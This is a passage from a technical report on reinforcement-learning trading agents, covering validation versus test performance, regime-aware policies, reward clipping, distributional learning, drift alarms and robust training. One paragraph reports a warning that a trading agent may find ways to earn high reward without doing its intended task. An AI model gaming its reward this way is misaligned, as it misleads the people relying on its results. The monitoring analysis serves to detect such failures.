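| Tesla, DDPG | 262.10% | 54.96% | 2.03 | 1.44 | 19.20% |
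| Bitcoin, buy and hold | 288.69% | −34.27% | 1.95 | −0.87 | 49.72% |
| Bitcoin, PG | 109.33% | −14.53% | 1.43 | −0.33 | 29.98% |
| Bitcoin, PPO | 190.07% | −33.80% | 1.58 | −0.85 | 59.18% |
| Bitcoin, DQL | 276.71% | −23.22% | 2.11 | −0.55 | 37.41% |
| Bitcoin, DDPG | 259.53% | 1.58% | 1.87 | 0.23 | 35.30% |

All four agents beat buy-and-hold on Bitcoin, although PPO did so by less than half a percentage point and with a larger drawdown. On Tesla, only DQL and DDPG beat it. Training returns did not predict these results, as PPO had gained 114,462 per cent on Tesla and 256,989 per cent on Bitcoin in training.

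DQL had the highest validation Sharpe ratio on both assets, so Neagu and colleagues entered it in the live competition. They didn't switch to DDPG after it did better in the test, because that would have meant selecting on the test results.

### Separating regime change from selection luck

Neagu and colleagues attribute the gap between validation and test results mainly to the change from a rising to a falling market, especially for Bitcoin. DQL's Sharpe ratio on Bitcoin fell by 2.66, from 2.11 to −0.55, but the Sharpe ratio of buying and holding Bitcoin fell by 2.82. DQL's performance improved relative to buy-and-hold, the standard it was trained on. It finished the validation period with 3 per cent less money than a buy-and-hold investor and the test period with 17 per cent more.

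PPO on Tesla is a clearer case of deterioration. It finished with 31 per cent more than buy-and-hold in validation and 12 per cent less in the test. Its Sharpe ratio fell by 1.51, but this could be ordinary noise, because with 324 validation days and 256 test days the difference between two independent Sharpe ratios has a standard error of about 1.3.

Choosing the best of 180 combinations could by itself have added as much as 2.4 to PPO's expected Sharpe ratio on the Tesla validation data, so some regression to the mean was likely even if the market had stayed the same.

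The market also changed, with Tesla's annualised volatility falling from about 60 per cent in validation to 35 per cent in the test. A single test period cannot show how much of PPO's decline came from that change, from selection luck or from noise in the test itself. It also cannot establish that DQL is good at trading Tesla, because DQL's result depended heavily on the timing of one reversal. DQL began the test by betting on a fall while the price rose, and had lost about a quarter of its money by November. It then switched to holding the shares and ended with a gain of 52.62 per cent.

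The agents' training data for Bitcoin included two large falls, one of 83 per cent after the 2017 bubble and another in 2022. But the researchers chose each agent's settings and saved version by its results in a validation period when the market rose almost throughout. A policy that handled falling markets well could have been rejected in favour of one that simply held Bitcoin.

More test periods would help separate the explanations. If a policy keeps its lead on fresh data from rising markets but loses it in falling ones, the regime is probably responsible. If it loses its lead in both, selection luck becomes more likely. Neagu and colleagues' three periods leave out the year from August 2024 to August 2025, which could have served as another test. They recommend walk-forward validation, which repeatedly trains on earlier data and checks the policy on the period that follows, but they did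 not have enough time for the computation. Several training seeds for each setting would help too.

### Giving the policy a regime label

Zhang's FR-LUX sorts market conditions into four regimes according to whether volatility is high or low and whether the assets are easy or hard to trade. It trains one network on all four regimes, with a label for the current regime as an extra input. Training weights the regimes equally, however rare each is in the data. In the earlier example, equal weights would turn the policy's average profit of 1 into an average loss of 0.5, so training would favour a policy that copes better with turbulence.

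A regime label is valuable when the best action for the same inputs differs between regimes. If the best position is 10 units long in one regime and 10 units short in another, a policy that can't distinguish them has to take the same position in both. Zhang proves that conditioning on the regime then gives an advantage that grows with the difference between the best actions. The proof treats the other inputs as the same in every regime. But in FR-LUX those inputs include measures of volatility and liquidity, so a network without the label could get much of the same information from them. The label may mainly make learning easier.

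Zhang tested FR-LUX in the four regimes at five levels of trading cost, from 0 to 0.5 per cent, with three seeds for each combination. FR-LUX had the highest average Sharpe ratio of the methods tested, and its average was positive in every regime. The ordinary PPO in the comparison also ignored trading costs in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the regime label. But Zhang reports that without the label, FR-LUX's results worsened faster as costs rose.

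The experiments treat the label as known, and Zhang acknowledges that a late or noisy label could reduce the advantage. Some delay is hard to avoid when the label comes from past prices. Suppose daily volatility jumps from 1 to 2 per cent, and the label changes when volatility over the last 20 days exceeds 1.5 per cent. If squared returns match their expected values, the label changes after nine days. With a five-day measure it would change after three, but in a calm market with normally distributed returns, that measure would exceed the threshold by chance on about 5 per cent of days, compared with 0.1 per cent for the 20-day measure.

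### Late and false switches

The same trade-off applies when a firm keeps several policies and switches between them. Suppose the right policy for a regime earns 1 a day, the wrong one loses 1 a day, a regime lasts 50 days, and each switch costs 2. A detector that takes nine days to recognize a new regime leaves 41 good days and nine bad ones, so the firm earns an average of 0.60 a day after the switching cost. A detector that takes three days would earn 0.84 a day if it caused no false switches. A false switch that lasts two days costs 4 in lost profit and another 4 for switching away and back. With one false switch per regime, the faster detector earns 0.68 a day, and with two it earns 0.52, less than the slower one.

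*Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (Asadi and Safabakhsh, 2026) tests switching among five learned policies, called experts. The system looks up the three past situations most similar to the present one. A language model then reads how each expert performed in the five days after those situations and chooses an expert. The paper compares this system with a fixed expert and with a simpler rule that chooses whichever expert did best over the last five days.

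| Market | Fixed expert | Best over last five days | Similar past situations | Best single expert in hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cryptocurrencies | 68% | 69% | 71% | 76.2% |
| Shares | 26% | 33% | 34% | 38.2% |
| Currencies | 3.2% | −0.4% | 4.3% | 4.3% |

In currency trading, switching experts based on the last five days turned a gain of 3.2 per cent into a small loss, which Asadi and Safabakhsh attribute to reacting to short-term noise. Knowing which expert won most often would not have helped much, because the expert that did best in 43 of the 88 weeks earned only 2.3 per cent overall. The expert with the highest total return came first in only six weeks.

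The gains from using similar past situations are less certain than they look in the table. Each figure comes from one run, and in no market did switching clearly beat the best single expert, though nobody could have known in advance which expert would be best. The fixed result for shares, 26 per cent, is also lower than the 28.9 per cent earned by the worst of the five experts when Asadi and Safabakhsh tested them separately. The two sets of results must therefore come from different set-ups, and the apparent gain from 26 to 34 per cent may be too large.

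The choice of language model mattered more than the choice between switching experts and keeping a fixed one. The table uses Qwen3.6-27B. With Gemma4-31B, the system earned 25.1 per cent on shares and lost 0.3 per cent on currencies, both worse than the fixed expert. With a smaller Gemma model, it did worse than the fixed expert in all three markets. Picking the best of three language models by test performance also favours lucky results.

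Asadi and Safabakhsh require a minimum estimated advantage before switching to a new expert, to prevent unnecessary switches. If every estimate of an expert's performance is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, an estimated advantage of more than $2\epsilon$ guarantees that the new expert is better. They use this rule to prove that adding a specialist never reduces expected performance. However, the proof needs a limit on the largest error, and they measured only an average error, about 11 per cent on their validation data. The proof also omits the cost of moving from one portfolio to another. A firm would have to add that cost to the margin, which would prevent more false switches but delay some correct ones.

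Neither a label nor a search for similar situations can identify a truly new regime. FR-LUX assigns the nearest of its four labels, and Asadi and Safabakhsh's system retrieves three past situations even if none is very similar. They instruct the language model to fall back on long-run averages when evidence is sparse, but those averages also come from the old market. A firm could stop trading when the nearest match is too distant, or retrain once it has enough new data. It could also train the policy in advance against a range of unfavourable dynamics.

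## Reward thresholds and the flagging of outliers

To notice that a market has changed, a firm needs a rule for when results are unusual enough to matter. A common choice is a reward threshold, a cut-off based on the distribution of past rewards. In training, developers use such thresholds to cap rewards so that a few extreme values don't dominate what the policy learns. In live trading, they use them to raise an alarm when results leave the normal range, so that somebody investigates. A threshold can also trigger an action directly, as it did for Gort and colleagues, whose agents sold everything when crypto volatility rose above a certain level.

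A threshold that works for capping rewards may be useless for flagging outliers. If rewards are normally distributed, a cap at one standard deviation either side of the mean changes 32 per cent of them, and an alarm at the same level would go off on about one step in three.

### RBC's reward formula

The patent application by Burhani and colleagues describes a capped reward for an execution agent. For a buy order, the calculation has five steps:

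1. Compute the VWAP of the agent's own purchases so far.
2. Subtract the market's VWAP and divide by the average spread. The result is the normalised slippage $v_t$.
3. Compute the change $\Delta_t=v_{t-1}-v_t$, which is positive when slippage has fallen.
4. Subtract the running mean $\mu$ of these changes and divide by their standard deviation $\sigma$.
5. Clip the result to the range from −1 to 1 and divide it by 10.

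Steps 4 and 5 together give the reward:

$$r_t=\frac{1}{10}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\Delta_t-\mu}{\sigma},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

Suppose the average spread is 2 cents, $\mu$ is 0 and $\sigma$ is 0.1. If slippage falls from 0.7 to 0.4 cents a share, $\Delta_t$ is 0.15, or 1.5 standard deviations. Clipping reduces this to 1 standard deviation, so the agent receives 0.1. If slippage instead jumps from 0.7 to 2.7 cents, the change is −10 standard deviations, and the agent receives −0.1. It would also have received −0.1 for a rise of only 0.2 cents.

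A separate rule covers the execution schedule, which sets how much of the order the agent should have completed by each point in time. If the agent goes outside a wide range around this schedule, it receives −1 instead of the ordinary reward. This is ten times the largest ordinary penalty, the one for the worst possible price change.

The formula caps outliers but doesn't show what caused them. A change of −10 standard deviations could come from a bad decision, a thin order book or an error in the price data, and the reward is −0.1 in each case. A developer who wants to know the cause has to record the unclipped value separately.

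The US patent office granted the application by Burhani and colleagues in August 2023, but a patent does not show what a firm has deployed. The application allows variants, including a simpler reward based on the plain difference between the agent's VWAP and the market's. Taylor, a former Borealis AI researcher, describes Aiden's state inputs in the slides *Reinforcement Learning* as trade secrets that RBC left out of its patent filings.

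### What clipping costs

This example compares three strategies, with the mean fixed at 0 and the standard deviation at 1. The averages have not yet been divided by 10, but that division doesn't affect the ranking.

| Strategy | Average reward | Average after clipping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gains 0.5 in 95% of steps, loses 12 in 5% | −0.125 | +0.425 |
| Gains 0.1 in every step | +0.100 | +0.100 |
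| Loses 0.5 in 95% of steps, gains 12 in 5% | +0.125 | −0.425 |

Training on the clipped reward would select the only strategy that loses money. A patient buyer could produce results like these by waiting with limit orders. It usually saves part of the spread, but sometimes the price rises before it has finished, and it has to pay much more for the remaining shares. The clipped reward would rank this strategy below the steady one only if the cap were above 7.5 standard deviations.

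The mean and standard deviation in RBC's formula are not fixed. If they settled at the losing strategy's own values, −0.125 and 2.72, the strategy's clipped score would still average +0.17. The schedule penalty could help more. With the original scaling, it would lower the average reward after division by 10 from 0.0425 to −0.0025 if every large loss also took the agent outside its schedule bounds. But the bounds are wide, and a large loss can occur without a breach.

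Clipping also makes the total reward depend on the path slippage takes. Without clipping, the changes $\Delta_t$ over a whole order add up to the total fall in slippage. Suppose slippage rises by five standard deviations in one step, then returns to its starting level by falling half a standard deviation in each of the next ten. With $\mu$ at 0, the clipped scores add up to $-1+10\times0.5=4$, a total reward of 0.4. An agent's average price can follow this path if it makes one expensive purchase and then many cheaper ones. Training might therefore reward a policy for making a large mistake and slowly recovering from it.

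The DQN algorithm clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1 when its developers first tested it on Atari video games. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) notes that an agent trained this way maximises how often it receives rewards rather than their sum, which can change its behaviour.

### Why developers clip anyway

Large rewards cause large updates to the network. In the losing strategy above, a loss of 12 counts 24 times as much as a gain of 0.5, so each update depends heavily on how many losses happen to be in the batch. A batch of 100 independent steps has a 26 per cent chance of containing three losses or fewer, which makes the strategy look profitable even without clipping. Clipping removes most of this variation, but in this case it consistently makes the losing strategy look profitable.

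Clipping also puts different tasks on a common scale. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), clipping helped DQN's developers find one step size for games with very different scores. An execution agent has a similar problem because the shares it trades differ widely in price, spread and volatility.

A developer could avoid some of the drawbacks of clipping with a method called Pop-Art, which rescales the network's training targets to a mean of zero and a variance of one. Whenever it changes the scale, it adjusts the last layer of the network so that the predictions stay the same. Rescaling preserves the relative size of rewards, so the loss of 12 still counts 24 times as much as the gain of 0.5. In the Atari experiments, Pop-Art replaced clipping without reducing overall performance, but it does not protect training from outliers.

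Another method compresses large values with a function $h$ instead of cutting them off. For example, $h(x)=\text{sign}(x)(\sqrt{|x|+1}-1)$ turns a gain of 0.5 into 0.22 and a loss of 12 into −2.61. The losing strategy would then average +0.08, which is closer to its true average than +0.425 but still has the wrong sign. Any function that compresses large losses more than small gains can give a losing strategy a positive average.

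The case for bounded rewards is strongest when the outliers are heavy-tailed errors, which can dominate the highest scores. Suppose a simulator produces one of the impossible fills described earlier in every 100 steps, for a gain of 50 standard deviations. Without clipping, these fills add 0.5 to the average reward, and the policy learns to look for them. With clipping, they add only 0.01. But clipping limits large real losses in the same way. A developer can train on clipped rewards and use unclipped results to choose between saved versions of the policy. This would have exposed the losing strategy, given enough data to include its losses.

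### Distributional reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates the average future reward of each action. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution, for example as a histogram or as a set of quantiles. The distribution satisfies

$$Z(s,a)\overset{D}{=}R(s,a)+\gamma Z(s',a')$$

where $Z(s,a)$ is the random total of future rewards after action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The $D$ means that both sides have the same distribution. A developer can use this distribution to choose actions by their CVaR instead of their mean. With CVaR at 5 per cent, the losing strategy above scores −12 a step and the steady one +0.1.

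Learning the distribution does not by itself solve the problem of outliers. Bossaerts, Huang and Yadav (2020), in *Exploiting Distributional Temporal Difference Learning to Deal with Tail Risk*, tested several methods on a simple investment problem. The agent observed one of two states and chose between two investments. The better investment, which depended on the state, paid 2.0 on average, and the other paid 1.5. The rewards were either normally distributed, drawn from a very heavy-tailed t distribution, or based on daily S&P 500 returns from 1970 to 2019. The table shows the percentage of 100 runs in which the agent had the right policy at the end of every episode after an initial exploration period.

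| Method | Normal rewards | Very heavy tails | S&P 500 returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67% | 1% | 42% |
| Distributional, with histogram | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Separate average of immediate rewards | 100% | 16% | 100% |
| The same, with less weight on outliers | 100% | 80% | 100% |

The histogram method did badly even when rewards were normally distributed. Bossaerts and colleagues blame its fixed range, from −30 to 30, which they chose because the true values were about 20. In one run with heavy tails, extreme rewards pushed the entire estimated distribution for some actions into the lowest bin. The range had in effect become another clipping threshold, which a method based on quantiles does not have.

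The best method gives an observation at a distance $d$ from the estimated mean a weight proportional to $1/(\nu s^2+d^2)$, where $s$ measures the spread and $\nu$ the heaviness of the tails. With $s=1$ and $\nu=1.1$, an observation 12 units away gets about 1/132 the weight of one at the mean. The method works because extreme gains and extreme losses were equally likely in the experiment. It would estimate an average close to 0.5 for the strategy that usually gains 0.5 and sometimes loses 12, which is a larger error than clipping made.

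The comparison also favours the last two methods because they average all past rewards. The ordinary method kept a fixed learning rate of 0.1, so its estimates depended mostly on the last few dozen rewards and never settled. Averaging all past rewards helps in a market that doesn't change, but it would slow an agent's adjustment after a regime change. The criterion is also strict. With S&P 500 returns, the ordinary agent was right at the end of 99 per cent of episodes, but it was right at the end of every episode in only 42 per cent of runs.

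The evidence for execution is thinner. Weston (2020), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Execution*, trained agents that estimate quantiles and evaluated one on a day of historical data. Its average return was 0.9904, against 0.99 for a TWAP schedule. The TWAP figure has only two decimals, so rounding could account for the difference. The estimated action values suggested overfitting after about 2,000 training episodes.

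A learned distribution could make alarms more precise because it depends on the state. Suppose the agent predicts that 1 per cent of orders will cost more than 10 cents a share in a calm market and more than 40 cents in a turbulent one. A cost of 25 cents would then raise an alarm only in the calm market. But the network learns these limits from its training data, so they may be wrong in a new regime. If the training rewards were clipped, the network had no data on the size of the largest losses.

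### How running statistics hide a regime change

A running mean keeps rewards on a stable scale as the market changes, which helps training but is a serious weakness in an alarm. Suppose rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then the mean falls to −2. The table shows what happens if the running statistics cover the last 100 steps.

| Steps since the change | Running mean | Running standard deviation | Normalised score of a reward of −2 |
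| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −2.00 |
| 25 | −0.5 | 1.32 | −1.13 |
| 50 | −1.0 | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| 100 | −2.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

After 100 steps, the policy is still doing as badly as just after the change, but its typical result now looks average. Partway through, the window contains results from both regimes, which raises the standard deviation and hides the change even before the mean has adjusted.

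A slow decline in reward may never look unusual. If the mean reward falls by 0.01 of its original standard deviation per step, the running mean lags behind it by about 0.5, so the typical score stays near −0.5. After 1,000 steps the mean reward has fallen by ten of its original standard deviations, but the typical score is the same as it was after 100.

Statistics over the whole history adjust more slowly. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) describes this approach as one way to normalise a network's inputs. The program subtracts the mean of all observations so far and divides by their standard deviation. If the policy has 10,000 steps of good history and then the same fall of 2 occurs, a typical new result scores −1.6 after 1,000 more steps and −0.7 after 10,000.

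Burhani and colleagues warn that a mean or standard deviation from historical data may be a poor basis for normalising inputs, since both can change with the market. A firm can keep two sets of statistics, one that adapts for training and one that stays fixed for monitoring. It should replace the fixed set only after someone has checked that the new results are acceptable.

### False alarms at three standard deviations

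Many monitoring systems raise an alarm when a value is more than three standard deviations from the mean. If rewards are normally distributed, this happens by chance on 0.27 per cent of days. It happens more often when the distribution has heavy tails. Bossaerts and colleagues fitted a t distribution to the S&P 500 returns in their experiment and estimated 3.29 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails). The table compares that distribution with a normal one that has the same standard deviation.

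| Distance from the mean | Chance per day, normal | Chance per day, heavy-tailed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 1 standard deviation | 31.7% | 20.1% |
| More than 2 | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| More than 3 | 0.27% | 1.4% |
| More than 5 | 0.00006% | 0.29% |

At three standard deviations, the heavy-tailed policy causes 3.5 false alarms in a year of 252 trading days, compared with 0.7 for the normal one. The firm would have to raise the threshold to 5.1 standard deviations to get back to 0.7, and would then miss many real problems. At two standard deviations the distributions barely differ, so a developer who tests only that threshold would not notice the heavy tails.

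These rates assume that the true standard deviation is known and that days are independent. But turbulent days tend to follow one another, so false alarms come in clusters. The S&P 500 is only a stand-in for a policy's rewards, which could have lighter tails for an execution policy scored against VWAP and heavier tails for one that sometimes has to buy quickly.

### Other kinds of alarm

A quantile alarm takes its threshold directly from past results. If the firm has 1,000 days of results, it can raise an alarm whenever a new day is worse than the tenth-worst of those days. This needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but a threshold for one day in 1,000 would depend on a single observation. The alarm also treats a result just past the threshold the same as a disastrous one.

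A CVaR alarm responds to the size of the losses. Suppose the five worst results in 100 days are −2.1, −2.2, −2.3, −2.5 and −3.0, which average −2.42. If the worst had been −30 instead, the 5 per cent quantile would be unchanged, but the average would be −7.82. But because one day can determine the result, the estimate is very noisy.

Neither alarm is good at finding a small, lasting decline. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, adds up moderately poor results until they amount to strong evidence:

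$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}-z_t-k)$$

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) alarm tracks $C_t = \max(0, C_{t-1} - z_t - k)$, where $z_t$ is the latest result in standard deviations from a fixed reference mean and $k$ is an allowance for normal variation. The alarm goes off when $C_t$ exceeds a limit. With $k=0.5$ and a limit of 5, each result of −1.5 adds 1 to $C_t$, so a run of them starting from $C_t=0$ triggers the alarm on the sixth. If results are independent and normally distributed, these settings give a false alarm about once in 930 observations. CUSUM detects a fall of one standard deviation in the mean after about 10 observations on average, while an alarm on single results with the same false-alarm rate takes about 52.

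Conformal alarms use ranks, so they don't need to assume a normal distribution. *E-valuator* (2025), which applies sequential tests to AI agents, cites a method of this kind for deciding when to retrain a model. In a simple version, the program ranks each new result from worst to best among all results so far and divides the rank by the number of results to get a value $p$ between 0 and 1. It then multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by $\frac{1}{2\sqrt p}$. A new result that is the worst of 100 has $p=0.01$ and multiplies the total by 5, while a middling one with $p=0.5$ multiplies it by about 0.71.

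If nothing has changed and the results were equally likely to come in any order, the total does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, however often the firm checks it. Two results in a row with $p=0.01$ would raise it from 1 to 25 and trigger an alarm. But clusters of turbulent days violate the assumption about order. New results also join the comparison group, so the alarm can gradually adapt to a decline, as a running mean does.

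Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, deal with rewards that are correlated within an episode and noisier in some parts of it than in others. In trading, an episode could be a parent order or a day. They weight each step using $\Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the rewards, and test the weighted sum $\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}X$, where $X$ lists the rewards and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones.

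Suppose a policy's morning and afternoon rewards are independent, with standard deviations of 5 and 1, and both averages fall by 1. The daily total falls by 2, which is only 0.39 of its standard deviation of 5.1. If the total is weighted by 1/25 for the morning and 1 for the afternoon, it falls by 1.02 of its standard deviations. A test on the weighted total needs about 6.8 times fewer days to detect the fall.

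To set the threshold, Greenberg and Mannor draw whole episodes at random from reference data and join them into many simulated monitoring periods. They run the test throughout each period, record the strongest evidence of a decline that appears by chance, and choose a threshold that only 5 per cent of the periods cross. This accounts for repeated testing. A firm that ran a separate 5 per cent test every day would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent days.

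In tests on three simulated control tasks, false alarms stayed close to 5 per cent. The weighted tests detected every increase in the penalty on the agent's actions, usually within a few episodes, while the plain mean and CUSUM detected few. The weighted test could fail when rewards fell in some steps but rose slightly in the most heavily weighted ones. Running several tests in parallel, with a threshold that accounted for all of them, was more reliable.

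The method assumes that episodes are independent and come from the same distribution. Drawing trading days at random breaks up clusters of volatility, so a threshold set this way would cause too many false alarms in turbulent periods. In one task, 300 reference episodes were enough for reasonable results. An execution desk may handle that many parent orders in a week or less, but a portfolio policy that produces one result a day would need more than a year to collect them.

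### How long detection takes

Even a well-chosen alarm needs enough data. Suppose a policy's annual Sharpe ratio falls from 2 to 0, and the firm wants a one-sided error rate of 5 per cent and a power of 80 per cent. It then has a 5 per cent chance of an alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. In daily terms, the fall is $2/\sqrt{252}=0.126$ standard deviations. The number of days needed is

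$$n=\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{2/\sqrt{252}}\right)^2\approx390$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal quantiles for the error rate and the power. This is more than a year and a half of trading with no profit on average. A fall of 4 in the Sharpe ratio would take 97 days to detect, and a fall of 1 would take 1,558 days, or about six years.

The calculation treats the original Sharpe ratio of 2 as known. If it was estimated from one year of live results, its standard error is about 1. No amount of later data would then give 80 per cent power, because the original estimate is too uncertain.

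The 390-day figure is also for a single test at the end of a fixed period. CUSUM can react sooner when the evidence is strong. Tuned to detect this fall in the Sharpe ratio with one false alarm in ten years, it would take about 280 trading days on average. That is still too long for a firm to wait to find out that a policy has stopped working.

Execution policies are easier to monitor because they complete many orders. Suppose slippage against VWAP has a standard deviation of 5 cents a share, and the average gets worse by 1 cent. By the same formula, a desk that handles 50 orders a day would need 155 orders, or about three days, to detect the change. If it measured slippage against the arrival price, with the standard deviation of 75 cents from the earlier example, it would need almost 35,000 orders, or nearly three years. The VWAP comparison can miss the agent's own price impact, however,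 so a firm would probably want to monitor both.

### Why unusually high rewards need checking

Most alarms respond only to poor results, so they would not flag the losing strategy that clipping favoured until its first large loss. Its results look excellent until then, and it has a 36 per cent chance of getting through 20 steps without such a loss.

High rewards can also come from a stale price feed, software that counts the same trade twice, or a policy that has begun to move its own benchmark. Taylor warns that an agent may find a way to earn a high reward without doing the intended task. If the firm keeps training such an agent on live results, the agent will do more of whatever earned the reward, and the behaviour may become harder to remove the longer the firm waits.

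Greenberg and Mannor note that their tests can be modified to look for improvements, since these may also be a reason for further training. One of their experiments shows that a higher average can hide a problem. After an agent had learned to balance a pendulum, they shortened the pole. The average reward rose, but rewards fell in the steps where they normally varied least. The weighted test detected this change, while a test for a lower average would not have.

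An upper threshold will flag some policies that are simply doing well, but the firm loses far less by checking a few good days than by discovering months later that the profits did not exist. It could start with the trades that contributed most to the profits and compare their recorded prices with the exchange's records.

### Monitoring inputs, fills and costs

Reward depends on unpredictable price movements as well as the policy's decisions, so it is noisier than other measurements. If 60 per cent of a policy's limit orders normally fill and the share drops to 50 per cent, the firm needs only about 150 independent orders to detect the change with the same error rate and power as before. An active policy can place that many in an hour. If the average spread doubles from 2 to 4 cents, the change may be clear within minutes, before it has much effect on total profit.

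Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, compared reward with other signals on a simulated running robot. They measured how well the robot's observations $S$ and actions $A$ predicted what it observed next, $S'$:

$$P=\frac{MI(S,A;S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $MI$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing $S$ and $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $S'$. The researchers also tracked the uncertainty about the next observation given the current observation and action, the reverse uncertainty, and the difference between the two. They disturbed 21 trained agents in eight ways, for example by adding noise to the sensors or increasing gravity.

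An alarm triggered by a three-standard-deviation move in any of the four measures detected 89.3 per cent of the disturbances. An alarm using the same threshold on reward detected 44.0 per cent. The median delay was 42 time windows for the four measures and 184 for reward. Each measure alone detected about 70 per cent, with a median delay of roughly 70 windows.

The comparison probably overstates the advantage. Hafez and colleagues counted any alarm after the disturbance as a detection and didn't run a dedicated test for false alarms. Each trial was long enough to contain about 120 separate windows after the disturbance. With normal, independent data, one measure would cross three standard deviations by chance in about 27 per cent of undisturbed trials, and at least one of four independent measures would do so in about 72 per cent. The four measures used here are related, so the true figure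 is likely to be lower, but some of the 89.3 per cent may well be due to chance. Some disturbances were also so mild that the reward may hardly have changed, leaving little for the reward alarm to detect.

A trading firm would still benefit from monitoring inputs, which can change before a loss, but it should use the values from before any clipping. Burhani and colleagues describe one version of the price inputs that divides the price change over the last 30 minutes by the average spread and clips the result to between −5 and 5. With an average spread of 2 cents, every move of more than 10 cents is recorded as −5 or 5. A $166 share with a daily volatility of 2 per cent moves by more than 10 cents in about 91 per cent of half-hours, so this input would hardly change if volatility doubled.

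Early signals can also be irrelevant. Trading volume may rise sharply because of a holiday or a change in a share index without making the policy any worse. The firm can use an alarm on inputs to decide where to look, but it still needs to check slippage and profit to tell whether the policy has deteriorated.

### From an alarm to an action

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats detecting a change and adapting to it as separate steps. It also notes that when one agent changes its policy, the other agents' rewards can change too. If a firm runs several policies in the same market, updating one could trigger an alarm on another that has not changed.

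The program in *DARLING* (2026) keeps a history of rewards and state transitions and tests both for changes. If either test finds one, the program resets the learning algorithm and empties the histories. To collect data for the tests, it first chooses actions at random during a calibration period. A trading firm could do this in a simulator, but random orders in a live market would be expensive. Every false alarm would also erase what the agent had learned and require another calibration period.

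The right threshold depends on how often policies fail. Suppose a policy breaks once in 1,000 trading days, and an alarm for poor results has the heavy-tailed false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent a day, half the two-sided rate given above. Even if the alarm always catches the real failure, about seven out of eight alarms are false. An analyst can easily investigate eight alarms in four years, but retraining or replacing the policy each time would be wasteful and could produce a worse one.

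The firm could require two signals before it acts, such as high slippage and a low fill rate on the same day. If each had a false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent and they were independent, both would occur by chance about once in 20,000 days. In a turbulent market they would often occur together, so the real rate would be higher. Waiting for the second signal also takes time, which matters most when losses are growing quickly. The firm can therefore also set a separate limit on total losses and reduce its positions as soon as losses reach it, without first establishing the cause.

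## Training for robustness and what it costs

An alarm goes off only after the market has changed, but a firm can also prepare a policy in advance by training it to do reasonably well in markets that differ from its training data.

### The worst case over a set of markets

Ordinary training maximises the average reward in one model of the market. Robust training starts with a set of models that the developer considers plausible, written $\mathcal P$, and looks for the policy that solves

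$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;E_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The minimum is a policy's expected reward in the model where that reward is lowest. Taking the maximum over policies gives the policy with the highest such minimum. The table compares two policies by their daily profit in two markets.

| Policy | Calm market | Stressed market | Average if 80% of days are calm | Worst market |
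| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | −6 | 6.8 | −6 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 1 |

Maximising the average selects A, and maximising the worst case selects B. If four fifths of future days are calm, B earns 2.6 a day less than A on average, a loss similar to an insurance premium. A has the higher average whenever more than 58 per cent of days are calm, but maximising the worst case selects B however common calm days are.

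The choice also depends heavily on which markets the developer includes in the set. Adding a third market in which A loses 8 and B loses 20 would make A the robust choice. A set that is too small gives no protection, but if the set is so large that it includes a market in which every active policy loses money, the robust choice is not to trade at all, since that earns zero in every market.

Maximising CVaR is a special case of this objective. CVaR at 5 per cent equals the lowest expected reward over all distributions that make no outcome more than 20 times as likely as the original model does. These distributions can make losses in the original model more likely, but they cannot add losses that the model rules out.

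### Sinkhorn sets

*Robustness in Sequential Decision Making Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies robust training to market making. Every minute, the agent sets how far its bid and ask are from the mid-price and what share of incoming orders it will trade. It observes the last ten minutes of its inventory, price changes, order counts and sizes, spreads and volatility. The reward is the distance from the mid-price earned on each share traded, minus trading costs and a penalty that grows with the square of the inventory.

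A group of neural networks forecasts the distribution of the next minute's market data. The robust agent assumes that the true distribution lies within a certain distance of this forecast. One way to measure that distance is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total of probability moved times how far it moves that turns one distribution into the other. Suppose the forecast is a spread of exactly 2 cents. Moving a tenth of the probability to 7 cents gives a distance of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A limit of 0.5 also allows a 5 per cent chance of 12 cents, or a spread of exactly 2.5 cents. Unlike the set of distributions behind CVaR, this set includes distributions that give some probability to outcomes the forecast rules out.

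Repeating that search at every step of training is slow. Chen and colleagues therefore use the Sinkhorn cost, which adds a penalty of size $\delta$ for concentrating the moved probability on a few outcomes. The worst case then has a form that the program can estimate from random samples:

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\left\{-\lambda\bar\varepsilon-\lambda\delta\,E_x\!\left[\ln E_z\!\left[e^{-G(z)/(\lambda\delta)}\right]\right]\right\}$$

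The program draws an outcome $x$ from the forecast and samples altered copies $z$ around it. $G(z)$ is the reward in that outcome plus the estimated value of continuing from there, and $\bar\varepsilon$ is the adjusted size of the set. The logarithm acts as a soft minimum. If two equally likely copies have $G$ values of 10 and −6, their average is 2, while the soft minimum is −5.3 when $\lambda\delta$ is 1 and 1.7 when $\lambda\delta$ is 100.

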